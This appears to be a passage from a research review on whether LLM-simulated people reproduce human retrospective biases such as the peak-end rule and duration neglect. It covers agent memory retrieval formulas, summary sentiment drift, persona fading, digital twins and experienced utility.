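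Telling the models to answer like a person with limited memory changed little on most of the tests, although it helped many models on the story-retelling task. GPT-5.4 became more human-like when given examples of real people's results from the same test, but not from a different memory test. An instruction such as "you remember this only vaguely" is therefore unlikely to make a simulated participant remember last year's holiday as a person would.

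A model that has the ratings for every moment can add them up. In the experiment with strangers' discomfort ratings, people judged the series 2-5-8-4 less aversive than 2-5-8. The longer series sums to 19 and the shorter one to 15, so a model that added them would reverse the human judgment. Duration would count in full, and the peak and the end would count only for what their ratings add to the total. Simulated participants have been hyper-rational in other experiments, so this is a realistic possibility.

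A model that averaged its earlier ratings would agree with people and appear to follow the peak-end rule. The wording of the question may determine whether a model adds or averages, since "How much discomfort was there?" suggests a total and "How uncomfortable was it?" suggests an average. Neither calculation can produce rosy retrospection, because a simulated participant that computes its retrospective evaluation from its own earlier ratings will remember the experience as exactly as good as it rated it at the time.

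A full record lets a model add up the moments but doesn't ensure that it will. The people who judged those discomfort ratings also had all the numbers and still neglected duration, and models have overweighted the latest result in a repeated game even with the entire history in the prompt. So a model could recall every moment perfectly and still show any of these biases, depending on how it combines the moments.

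Researchers can also force a model to forget. Wang and colleagues let models read the material and write notes into four labelled slots, then made them answer from the notes alone. This brought the scores closer to people's on most tests, but the models made different errors. When recalling a list of digits, people followed one wrong digit with another 71% of the time, compared with 94% for the models with notes. These models often cut the list short, giving 3-1-0-3-4 for 3-1-0-3-4-1-3-1.

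If the same happened to a list of pain ratings, the final ratings would be lost first, the opposite of an end effect. Notes about a story might differ, because a model that can keep only four would probably keep the ones about dramatic moments. So a memory limit that produces human-like scores may not produce human-like judgments of the past.

### Time that exists only as text

Someone in a waiting room feels the time pass, whether or not it later affects their opinion of the visit, but a language model has nothing comparable. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long they would take to complete 68 tasks, such as writing code or a summary. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The estimates of two smaller open models were not significantly related to the real times.

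Models still misjudged how long a task took after doing it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8, and it reported "30 seconds" for multi-step jobs that had lasted ten minutes. The models' estimates seemed to depend on how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was the quicker one, GPT-5 identified the slower task only twice. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from text how long tasks take people, and a prompt can give them the current time, but they have no access to their own speed or to elapsed time.

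These results concern a model's own working time, which is different from time in a story. Bao and Srikumar found that models can infer from a few lines of text that an empty evening will feel long to a character. But the working-time results do rule out a simulated patient feeling that an examination is dragging on, so duration can affect the simulation only through a stated figure or a larger amount of text.

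The researcher's choice of format affects how visible duration is. "She waited for four hours" contains one number, which a model may use or ignore. If the same wait is written as forty-eight entries at five-minute intervals, each reporting that she is still waiting, it fills most of the prompt. A simulation might neglect duration in one format and not in the other, much as people neglected it in a series of numbers but not in a graph. The choice of format does not obviously affect rosiness.

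### Retrieving a few memories

In a long simulation, the agent needs a past that it can consult. *Too Human to Model* (2025) points out that language models have no persistent memory, so whoever builds the simulation has to store the history with time stamps, help the agent find the right parts and tell it to use them. The best-known solution comes from the town of generative agents that Park and colleagues built. When an agent has to act or answer, the program scores every entry in its memory:

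score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of simulated time since the agent last retrieved the entry.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The language model assigns it when the entry is made, on a scale from purely mundane (brushing teeth) to extremely poignant (a break-up or a college acceptance).
- Relevance is the similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them.

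The program rescales each term so that the lowest value in memory becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights *α* are 1. The program then puts as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit.

For example, an agent might have met a friend 20 times, once a week. Eighteen of the meetings were coffees, each with a feeling of +2 on a scale from −10 to +10 and an importance of 2. The fifth meeting was a quarrel and the twelfth was the friend's wedding. Just after the last coffee, an interviewer asks how the friendship has been, and the agent can use only five memories to answer. All the meetings are about equally relevant, so recency and importance determine which memories it uses.

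| Meeting | Feeling | Importance | Rescaled recency | Rescaled importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, the wedding | +9 | 9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20, coffee | +2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, the quarrel | −7 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 19, coffee | +2 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 18, coffee | +2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 17, coffee (not retrieved) | +2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

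The agent retrieves the wedding and the quarrel because they are important, and the last three coffees because they are recent. If there were 20 more coffees between the wedding and the final three meetings, the sum of the feelings would rise from 38 to 78, but the agent would retrieve the same five memories, so the interviewer should get much the same answer. If no coffees are added but the last one goes badly, with a feeling of −4, the average of the five retrieved memories drops from 1.6 to 0.4, while the average of all 20 meetings drops only from 1.9 to 1.6.

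This is arithmetic, and no experiment has shown that agents answer this way. But it shows how duration neglect and extra weight for the peak and the end could arise in a program without anyone designing them in. The resemblance to people is also imperfect. The peak-end rule would give the friendship (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5, but the agent also retrieves the quarrel, because the importance scale treats good and bad events alike, and the model still has to weigh the five memories.

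The effect of the end should fade quickly. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 per hour, so it halves in just under six days. Three weeks after the last coffee, it will have fallen to 0.08, and the agent will have stored many newer memories. The wedding and the quarrel keep their importance indefinitely. In people, by contrast, both the peak and the end lose predictive power after some weeks.

Recency is also measured from the last time a memory was retrieved, so asking about an old event can make it recent again. An agent who has just talked about the quarrel is more likely to retrieve it in the next few days. Frequent interviews could therefore change the memories that a simulated longitudinal study is meant to measure.

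Park and colleagues chose these settings because they worked well, and did not fit them to human memory. As *Learning What to Remember* (2026) notes, the weights are set by hand and the score affects only retrieval, not how the agent stores events or whether it forgets them. Many other projects have nevertheless adopted the formula. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025), which applies agent memory to mobile networks, calls it the de facto default. The paper also warns that retrieving useful memories is a different goal from retrieving a representative sample. An agent needs a representative sample to judge a friendship overall.

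The limit of five memories is an assumption that could weaken the derivation. A current model could easily read the records of all 20 meetings, or all 40, so the bias might vanish if someone switched to a newer model and gave the agent the full record.

Park and colleagues call the other feature reflection. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the 100 latest entries and prompts it for general questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and stores the model's conclusions as new memories. In one example, an agent named Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection he chose the neighbour he ran into most often, and with it he chose a fellow student who shared his interest in research.

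The number of meetings affected the first of Klaus's answers, so adding more mild meetings can sometimes make a difference. Many similar entries can fill the available places when no important event competes with them. Reflection made the answer depend less on the number of meetings, which suggests that it would strengthen duration neglect, although this is a single example.

### Feelings in memory

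Retrieving an event doesn't guarantee retrieving how it felt. Xie and colleagues call it "event-affect decoupling" when a system recovers the right emotion but ties it to the wrong event. For example, if asked how someone felt when they won their first award, the system might retrieve a memory of them passing a test and still answer correctly that they were happy.

The system made the reverse error, the right event with the wrong emotion, only when it inferred emotions from the text instead of reading stored labels. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, also had trouble expressing emotions. When its prompt contained both the right event and the right emotion label, a classifier detected that emotion in only a third of its responses.

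Swapping one happy memory for another may do little harm to an overall judgment of a friendship. Inferring feelings after the event is riskier, because the memory then takes on the feelings the model predicts for such events. An agent who was miserable at a wedding could remember it as joyful. This would look like rosy retrospection for weddings and holidays, but it would make a painless visit to the dentist seem worse than it was. People also seem to rely on such general beliefs once several weeks have passed. Storing the agent's rating from the time with the event prevents the error and removes this source of rosiness.

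A designer can also make emotion affect which memories an agent retrieves. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a separate store of emotional memories. The program finds the 30 that best match the situation, then keeps the ten with the strongest emotion. In three invented conflicts, such as a colleague taking credit for the agent's idea, this retrieved an average of 9.3 of the ten memories that the researchers had marked in advance as central, compared with five when choosing by similarity alone. The central memories may already have had high emotional scores, in which case the test partly guaranteed the improvement. Five people rated the agent's responses without knowing which version had produced them, and their ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

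This rule would strengthen the effect of the peak but not the effect of the end, because it contains no recency term. An agent with this memory might therefore show only the peak part of the peak-end rule.

An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* adds a negativity bias to an agent's memory, inspired by psychological evidence that bad events have stronger effects than good ones. The memory retrieval score gets a fourth term, the strength of the feeling on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the feeling was bad. Two simulated baristas with the same personality work under a moody manager, and only one has the modified memory. The book describes the effects as measurable but reports no data.

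In the friendship example, suppose the tenth meeting was slightly disappointing, with a feeling of −3 and an importance of 3. Under the original formula it scores 0.14, too low to displace the coffee in meeting 18. With the extra term it scores 0.59 and replaces the coffee, which scores 0.39. The average feeling of the retrieved memories falls from 1.6 to 0.6, although the meetings are the same.

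Giving bad events more weight is the opposite of rosy retrospection. Psychologists have evidence that bad events affect people more than good ones, but also that unpleasant feelings fade faster. A designer who builds in only the first effect may make an agent's feelings fade in a less human way. The program could imitate the second effect by letting the strength of bad feelings decay faster than that of good ones.

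In people and other animals, a bad mood makes bad memories easier to recall. Nobody appears to have established whether something similar happens in language models. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on model states that might function like good and bad feelings, found that none of the studies it examined had tested for effects on memory.

### Summaries and a positive tone

Simulations often replace old memories with summaries. For instance, Park and colleagues' agents plan each day from a summary of the day before. If summaries made the past sound better than it was, simulated people could show rosy retrospection without any change in how they judge past events.

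The strongest support for this idea comes from a study of news summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski et al., 2026) compared 13,777 articles with summaries produced by AI tools in three web browsers. The summaries were more neutral than the original for 34.8% of negative articles, and more negative for only 8.8% of neutral articles. The tools toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 2.3% of the others. They were less consistent about fear, which they reduced in 21.2% of cases and introduced in 11.7%.

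But Xia and colleagues measured only negative emotions, and a tool that dulled every emotion would give the same result. Studies that measured changes in both directions suggest this general dulling. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models summarise product reviews and news interviews. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. With interviews, changes from neutral to negative were nearly as common as changes from negative to neutral.

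*CLEAR* (2025) found a similar drift towards neutral when Llama 3.1 rewrote people's arguments. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization* (2026) attributes such drift to training on human preferences, which favours safe and predictable language.

If summaries dulled the feelings in a simulated person's memories, bad episodes would seem better in memory and good ones worse. The evidence for rosy retrospection in people comes mainly from trips they enjoyed, so a simulation that relied on summaries would probably make such trips seem worse in memory, whereas people remember them as better than they felt at the time. The simulation would do better at reproducing how feelings fade over time, but unpleasant feelings would fade faster than pleasant ones, as they do in people, only if the summaries dulled them more.

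Repeated summarising could also shift the balance between the peak and the end by weakening old peaks relative to recent events. If each yearly summary kept 80% of a feeling's strength, the quarrel would shrink from −7 to about −2.3 after five years. This year's coffees, not yet summarised, would keep their full +2.

However, a summary may underrepresent the end of the period it covers. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the first third of a text slightly more than the last third. News and reviews often put the main point first, so this may not hold for a diary. Duration is the easiest detail to lose in a summary, because "they met for coffee most weeks" could describe either 18 coffees or 38.

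Training a model to sound cheerful would produce rosy retrospection only if it raised retrospective evaluations more than moment ratings. If it raised every rating by one point, the difference between the two would stay the same. The effect on retrospective evaluations could be larger if the details of an event constrain the moment rating, while a question asked months later leaves the model freer to answer in its usual tone.

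An agent could also show little softening of bad memories because it reported little negative emotion at the time. *Can Generative Agents Predict Emotion?* (2024) found this muted response in agents running on GPT-3.5 as upsetting stories unfolded, and suggests that a bias in the model may be responsible.

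## Do simulated people change over time as real people do?

A simulation can reproduce a retrospective bias only if the simulated moments are realistic. If a simulated employee has a bad day on Tuesday but doesn't feel bad at the time, a mild memory of it on Friday isn't evidence about how the simulation remembers. Current models usually get the direction of a change right but are much less accurate about its size. No published study seems to have followed simulated people through years of experience while recording how each part of it felt.

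### Six days at work

The closest test of simulated moments is Vaid and Whillans's (2026) *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*. They created 300 fictional employees, with personalities drawn at random to match published population norms, and followed them through six workdays. One language model wrote a portrait of each employee and a story about each day, based on circumstances the researchers varied. Thirty-six models from nine developers then read the same stories and answered as the employees, rating their work engagement, creativity, trust in the team and psychological safety (confidence that the team tolerates awkward questions and admitted mistakes) at 5:30 each simulated afternoon.

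Vaid and Whillans analysed the 34 models that completed the task. Every model read the same stories, so differences between their ratings can't come from the events. Because no real person had lived through the six days in the stories, Vaid and Whillans compared the models with published findings about people.

On average, the models reproduced the direction of 84.3% of the published relations between personality and these states, such as higher engagement among more conscientious employees. However, the prompt included each employee's usual level and range for every state, and the researchers had calculated the usual levels from the employee's personality using published relations. A model that stayed close to those levels would get many of the directions right. In a fairer test, a day's circumstances moved employees' ratings above or below their own averages in the expected direction for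 72.6% of relations.

These daily effects were far too small. The correlation between a day's circumstances and its ratings was about 0.05, while published human figures run from 0.20 to 0.70. Circumstances therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the simulated ratings, compared with at least 4% in people.

The simulated days still varied, and for 26 of the 34 models, the split between daily fluctuations and lasting differences between employees was close to the human one. The fluctuations were probably not random, because rating the same stories again gave almost the same numbers. The models seem to have reacted consistently to something in the stories, but mostly not to the circumstances that should have mattered. A simulated week can therefore have a clear worst day, and so a peak, in the wrong place.

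Vaid and Whillans suggest that models report an average of the plausible responses and that post-training favours moderate answers. Both would make the ratings too mild, but that alone doesn't lower a correlation, which stays the same if every reaction shrinks by half. A better explanation, which they also suggest, is that the circumstances shape a story and the story then shapes a rating, so some of the circumstances' influence may be lost at each step. All the models read the same stories, so a weakness in the stories would affect every model. Asking people to rate those stories would show how much of the problem comes from the stories themselves.

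The choice of states may also have contributed. About three-quarters of the variation in the four states consists of lasting differences between people, which leaves little day-to-day variation. When Vaid and Whillans switched to exhaustion, fatigue and flow, which vary more from day to day, the correlations were between 0.058 and 0.075, compared with 0.023 for the original states in the same analysis. The higher correlations were still well below 0.20.

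Larger models were no better at this. Gemma-2-27B, a mid-sized open model, came closest to matching people's daily fluctuation, just ahead of GPT-5.5. No model met more than three of the six criteria for human-like ratings over time, and few matched the overall distribution of people's answers.

Six days is too short to estimate how much one day's mood carries over into the next, as the researchers acknowledge. The rating prompt also contained only the current day's story, so a bad Monday could affect Tuesday's ratings only if Tuesday's story mentioned it. The benchmark tests the kind of moment ratings that a peak-end study would need, but it doesn't test the peak-end rule because nobody asked the employees on the last day how the week had been.

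### Predicting answers decades later

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems and colleagues used a much longer record, the Americans' Changing Lives study, which interviewed the same people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. A model received a person's earlier answers and related facts about them, and had to predict an answer from 2019. In one example, a person talked on the telephone with friends, neighbours or relatives two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011, and the model had to choose their 2019 answer from the same list of options.

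The most accurate of 35 open models, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time. To see how quickly accuracy might improve, Ziems and colleagues also tested 85 smaller models that differed only in size and amount of training. Predictions improved steadily but slowly as training compute increased. Extending the trend, they estimate that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much compute, and that accuracy would eventually level off at about 77%.

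Yi 1.5 34B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. A thousand times that, the first of these figures, would be a very large but conceivable training run. The ceiling of 77% may partly reflect people's own inconsistency. Participants in Park and colleagues' study, who answered different questions, matched their own answers only 79.5% of the time after two weeks.

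Overall accuracy is a weak measure of whether a model can predict change, because a program that always repeated the 2011 answer would be right about everyone whose answer stayed the same. The important cases for simulating a life are the people who changed, such as someone who phoned people daily in 2011 but hardly phoned anyone by 2019.

The same paper tested how well models predict people's choices in the collection of psychological experiments on which Binz and colleagues trained Centaur. Larger models made better predictions in most of the experiments. The exceptions included some experiments on risk aversion and one in which people could earn more by working out that the rewards of different options were linked. In that experiment, additional compute made no difference.

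Ziems and colleagues offer different explanations for these failures. One person's attitude to risk can vary from session to session, so there may be no stable pattern for a model to learn. When rewards are linked, people and models may use different shortcuts to find the link and apply it to new problems. Other difficult experiments involved people who are rare in the training text, or tasks that looked similar but required different strategies.

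A lack of relevant training could also have been the cause, so the researchers fine-tuned seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments. They then checked the five experiments where performance had improved least with model size. Larger models did significantly better on only one of these, a study of how patience relates to exploring new options. These models also did better on two comparison experiments where performance had already improved strongly with size, so the fine-tuning worked.

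These results give no general rule about biases, because larger models simulated people better in some experiments on biases but not in others. But they make it risky to assume that a larger model will weight the peak and the end of an experience more like a person does. All the models were raw text predictors with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger, post-trained models that most researchers now use.

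Training a model on real life histories can help more than making it larger. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on the histories of about 52,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel and tested it on another 13,000. Each history lists dated events such as finishing school, marrying, changing jobs or receiving a diagnosis. The model correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. It could also generate the rest of a person's history. These continuations covered 23 years on average, and the kinds of events in them overlapped with the real ones by 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1.

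LifeSentence can also estimate satisfaction from a list of events, and its estimates fall after a diagnosis, as people's ratings do. This is the best evidence that a language model can track a feeling over many years. But the model learned the pattern from the panel's own satisfaction ratings, and the result describes the average person, so it doesn't show whether the model can predict who recovers quickly. The panel records satisfaction once a year, as an overall judgment, so the model has no data on how people felt in the months between. It also predicts a single future for each person without estimating how likely that future is, which Liu and colleagues want to fix before anyone applies the model to individuals.

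### Digital twins during the pandemic

Zhang and Ma tested whether digital twins respond to the time they are supposed to be living in. They used an American study that surveyed the same people 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. For each survey, a twin received the person's demographic details and some of that month's answers, then predicted the others.

For the survey of 8 August 2020, Zhang and Ma gave the twins the correct date, a past date, a future date or none. Some prompts described the real pandemic, and others an invented one. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8% in every condition, and two other models were just as steady. Only gpt-oss-120b did somewhat worse with past dates or the invented pandemic. Adding dates and background to all 16 surveys didn't consistently improve accuracy either. The models could usually state the date and events when asked,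 so the information was available to them but had little effect on their survey answers.

Zhang and Ma conclude that twins have limited sensitivity to time, but part of the result has a simpler explanation. Each twin already had the person's own answers from the same survey, including answers about the pandemic, and someone's reported fears in August 2020 convey more about their state of mind than the date does. The researchers also rebuilt each twin from new answers every time, so no twin had to change from April to August on its own, as it would in a simulated longitudinal study.

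The twins were better at predicting how one person's answers differed from question to question than at predicting which people would score high on a given question. In the 16 bias experiments and a pricing study, correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Twins also tended to overestimate low answers and underestimate high ones. These errors would make it hard to use twins to study retrospective biases that depend on differences between people, such as whether those who feel more relief at the end remember less pain.

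The bias experiments may indicate which human biases simulations reproduce. Zhang and Ma's twins always chose the best betting strategy and rarely refused the vaccine. Biases that follow from typical wording were more likely to persist, as in the bank teller problem, where the description sounds like a feminist. Other human biases may come from limits on attention, memory and time that a model doesn't share. If so, a simulated patient might follow the peak-end rule when a story emphasizes the worst moment, but not when the same episode appears as a list of ratings.

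Even when a twin's questionnaire score is correct, it may not mean the same thing as a person's. With rich personal data, twins reproduced people's personality scores fairly well, along with the links between those scores and other measures. But the individual questions were related to one another differently in twins. In one dataset, more than half of the questions contributed significantly more or less to their trait in twins than in people, and in another, fewer than half did. A one-point rise over a year might therefore reflect a different change in a twin than in a person.

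In December 2020, participants also wrote down their memories of the pandemic, and Zhang and Ma had twins do the same. The participants named more specific people and places than the twins did, and their texts varied more in length. Giving the twins more personal data made their texts more like the participants' in how strongly they expressed nostalgia, threat and three other themes, but not in style. These scores came from comparing the texts with word lists, so they don't show whether anyone remembered the year as better than it had felt.

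### Satisfaction with life

Studies of life satisfaction have much larger samples. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six current models the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. In the table, income is the person's own estimate of where their household stands in their country, on a ten-step scale. The last column is the typical standard deviation among people on the same step.

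| | Rise in satisfaction per income step | Spread within an income step |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.217 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 |

All six models reproduced the link between income and satisfaction but made it slightly too strong. They also made people on the same income step too similar, reducing the spread in satisfaction by between 24% and 60%. But the models mostly matched how that spread differs across income steps. Satisfaction varies most among the poorest people, and every model's predictions showed this once Powdthavee adjusted for the overall loss of spread.

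Much of the compression follows from the question. The prompt asked for the answer the person would "most likely" give, which calls for a best guess. If *Y* is a person's answer and *X* is everything in their profile, the variation in human answers has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

Human answers vary both between people with different profiles and among people with the same profile. An ideal guesser gives everyone with the same profile the same answer, so its guesses leave out the variation among those people. If profiles explain a quarter of the variance in human answers, the guesses will have half the human standard deviation. Ordinary regression has the same limitation, and it also compressed the spread in Powdthavee's comparison.

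Random variation could restore the missing spread in a single survey, but over time it also matters whether that variation is lasting or temporary. Some people stay more satisfied than their circumstances suggest for decades, while others were just having a good week when surveyed. A simulation should draw a lasting difference once and keep it for the person's life, but draw a temporary one again for each survey. The wrong choice produces people whose satisfaction either never changes or jumps around from year to year, and researchers can't tell which choice is right from a survey taken at one time.

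Differences between people are also a poor guide to what happens when one person's life changes. In a follow-up, Powdthavee altered only the income in 2,000 profiles, and Claude Sonnet 5's predictions of satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per income step. A researcher running a simulation might treat this as the effect of a pay rise. Data that follow the same people are needed to show whether a real person's satisfaction rises that much and how long it stays higher.

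*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of four older models, was less favourable. It found the largest errors among the least satisfied people. After adjustment for people's circumstances, real differences between countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but most of the differences the models predicted were within half a point. The models also understated the effect of income, the opposite of the newer result. The newer models may be better, but the results may also differ because the earlier analysis held education, health and other factors constant, while the figures in the table are not adjusted for them.

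The difficulty of simulating very dissatisfied people matters for the peak-end rule because the worst periods of a life should dominate the memory of it. If a simulation makes those periods closer to average, the peak becomes harder to distinguish from the average.

### Personas that fade

A long simulation also requires the model to keep playing the same person. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. At three points, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire as its character, and three of the seven models rated the character's symptoms from the conversation so far. Both measures used a scale from 0 to 36.

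The self-descriptions of characters with severe symptoms barely changed, scoring 28.2 after six turns and 28.4 after eighteen, while the raters' scores fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For characters with moderate symptoms, the raters' scores fell from 13.2 to 10.8, again with no change in the self-descriptions. In the severe condition, the decline in raters' scores ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

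This doesn't prove that the characters faded. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms rarely show, or that the raters may judge long texts differently. But other research also suggests that characters fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models in long dialogues return towards their ordinary behaviour, and do so faster when they have a task to complete than when the conversation is about the character. Characters also fade in larger models, but less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which drift appeared within eight rounds, possibly because the original instructions have less influence as the conversation grows.

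In a study of memory, fading would most affect the end of an experience. A gloomy character who gradually takes on the model's usual cheerfulness will report better feelings in the last weeks, whatever happens in them. If the character then looks back on the whole experience favourably, a researcher might attribute this to the peak-end rule, even though the happy ending was an artefact of fading.

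The steady self-descriptions are also a problem, since they may result from the fixed character description that the model can consult whenever it fills in a questionnaire. Similarly, if the prompt describes someone as an optimist, the model may answer a retrospective question by reporting a good year without using anything that happened during it. A fixed description also prevents a kind of change that longitudinal studies are designed to measure, such as a real person becoming less anxious between the ages of 30 and 40.

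### A friendship or years of practice

A simulated friendship can probably be believable in outline. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Chang and colleagues in which models produced friendship networks that resembled real ones in how many ties they had and how tightly those ties clustered. But a network can be accurate about who is friends with whom even if no friendship in it feels like a real one. The workplace study suggests that a simulated quarrel would usually lower trust, as it should, but perhaps by the wrong amount. A researcher could use such a simulation to choose questions for a study of real friends, but not to estimate how much one quarrel matters compared with ten years of meeting for coffee.

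Designers who simulate long relationships are also tempted to skip the uneventful periods. *RELATE-Sim* (2025) simulates couples at turning points and evaluates the results on data from real couples followed over time. This is a sensible way to study commitment, because turning points may decide whether a couple stays together. But it leaves out the ordinary time in between, which people seem to neglect when they look back. A simulation without most of that time can't show duration neglect.

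Years of practice are even harder to simulate. A person learning the violin starts with almost no skill, improves unevenly and has to retain old pieces while learning new ones. Ziems and colleagues found that scale did little to improve predictions of people's choices in an experiment on learning new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. A model playing a beginner also has to leave out knowledge a beginner would lack, and personas fade fastest in goal-directed conversations such as lessons. As the persona fades, the simulated beginner may start giving expert answers about bowing technique, which would look like progress.

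Even a perfectly steady character may be unrealistic. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which examines simulated students, treats stability and resemblance to real people as separate questions. Without human data, researchers can't know how much a simulated learner should change. To judge whether a simulated violinist's bad months were bad enough and came at the right time, they would need real violinists' ratings of their enjoyment and frustration, collected throughout several years of practice.

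## Is a reproduced bias fidelity or a defect?

Whether a simulation should reproduce a retrospective bias depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. That may be what people will say or choose, how their lives felt as they lived them, or what they would endorse after careful thought with all the facts. The same simulated person can be accurate on one of these and inaccurate on the others.

Suppose that a woman called Nora takes up the violin. She practises 240 hours a year for five years and then plays in a two-hour concert that goes beautifully. Her moment ratings run from −10 to +10, with 0 for a neutral feeling. Of her 1,200 hours of practice, 900 are tedious (−1) and 300 are pleasant (+2), while the concert is superb (+9). The sum of her feelings is

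900 × (−1) + 300 × 2 + 2 × 9 = −282,

so the average hour was slightly unpleasant. The concert is both the most intense moment and the last one, which gives a peak-end score of 9 out of 10. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how closely people follow the peak-end rule over five years, but they show how far apart the answers can be.

### What people will say or choose

If Nora's music school wants to know how many former pupils will recommend its course, the bias is part of what it needs to predict. Anthis and colleagues make the same point about opinions. If English people have a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English people should express that view. Similarly, a simulated Nora who added up her hours and called the course a slight disappointment would poorly predict what real pupils tell their friends.

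Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people base decisions on memory. In *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues followed 41 students through a holiday. Beforehand, the students predicted how much they would enjoy it. During the trips of 4 to 11 days, handheld computers prompted them seven times a day to rate their feelings and enjoyment. They rated the holiday again a few days after coming home and four weeks after it ended. About a week later, they said on a seven-point scale whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

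Students who had expected, experienced or remembered a better holiday were more eager to repeat it, with the weakest link for expectations and the strongest for memories. When Wirtz and colleagues put all three into one statistical model, only memory predicted the wish to go again. How the holiday had felt affected that wish only through its influence on memory. This is notable because experience was measured by averaging dozens of ratings, which is more reliable than the few questions about memory answered weeks later.

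With only 41 students, the study could have missed a modest direct effect of how the holiday felt. The students gave the memory rating and the wish about a week apart, and both were summary judgments, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Wirtz and colleagues also point out that they measured a desire, not an actual booking. But the result fits the cold-water experiment, where people made a real choice and most chose the trial they remembered as less painful.

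The students remembered more enjoyment and more pleasant feelings than they had reported during the holiday, but also more unpleasant feelings. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the neutral stretches between notable events. A simulation that only made memories more pleasant would match the students' remembered enjoyment but not their remembered worry and irritation. The students' expectations also influenced their memories beyond what the holiday could explain, so a simulated Nora may need some record of what she hoped for when she bought the violin.

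Some choices depend more on present feelings than on memory. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure and pain as signals to continue or stop an activity, while memories determine whether one returns to a situation later. Whether Nora puts the violin down after twenty minutes probably depends on how practice feels that evening, while whether she signs up for another course depends more on what she remembers. A simulation with the right retrospective bias but inaccurate moment ratings might predict the recommendations well but not which pupils give up in the second year.

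Whether people show the bias also depends on how the episodes are presented. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people chose between descriptions of a short painful episode and a longer one that contained the same pain plus more. They almost always chose the shorter one. When people judged such episodes one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. A faithful simulation should therefore show the bias when it judges episodes separately, but not when it compares them directly.

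### How it felt at the time

Now suppose a health ministry wants to know whether learning an instrument makes people's lives more pleasant during the years they spend on it. The ministry needs to measure Nora's experienced utility rather than her fond memory. The case for calculating that utility as a sum depends on the assumptions that Kahneman and colleagues set out.

Two of those assumptions imply that the longer cold-water trial is no better than the shorter one. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial leaves the total unchanged, and making those seconds painful can't improve it.

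Nora's five years mix good and bad hours, so judging them takes stronger assumptions. One is that replacing any part with a better one always improves the whole. This would be false if it were about activities, because how a strenuous afternoon walk compares with reading a book depends on whether someone spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that their assumption is about feelings. If the tennis has made the walk exhausting, the ratings during the walk will already reflect that.

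The sum also gives every date the same weight. An hour of boredom counts equally in the first year and the fifth, and reordering the same feelings would not change the total. Economists often accept that people give less weight to the distant future, which makes sense from the standpoint of someone deciding now. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the total for a whole period is not taken from any such standpoint, so there is no reason to favour one date over another. Mitrouchev, in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with both the equal weighting assumption and the one about replacing parts.

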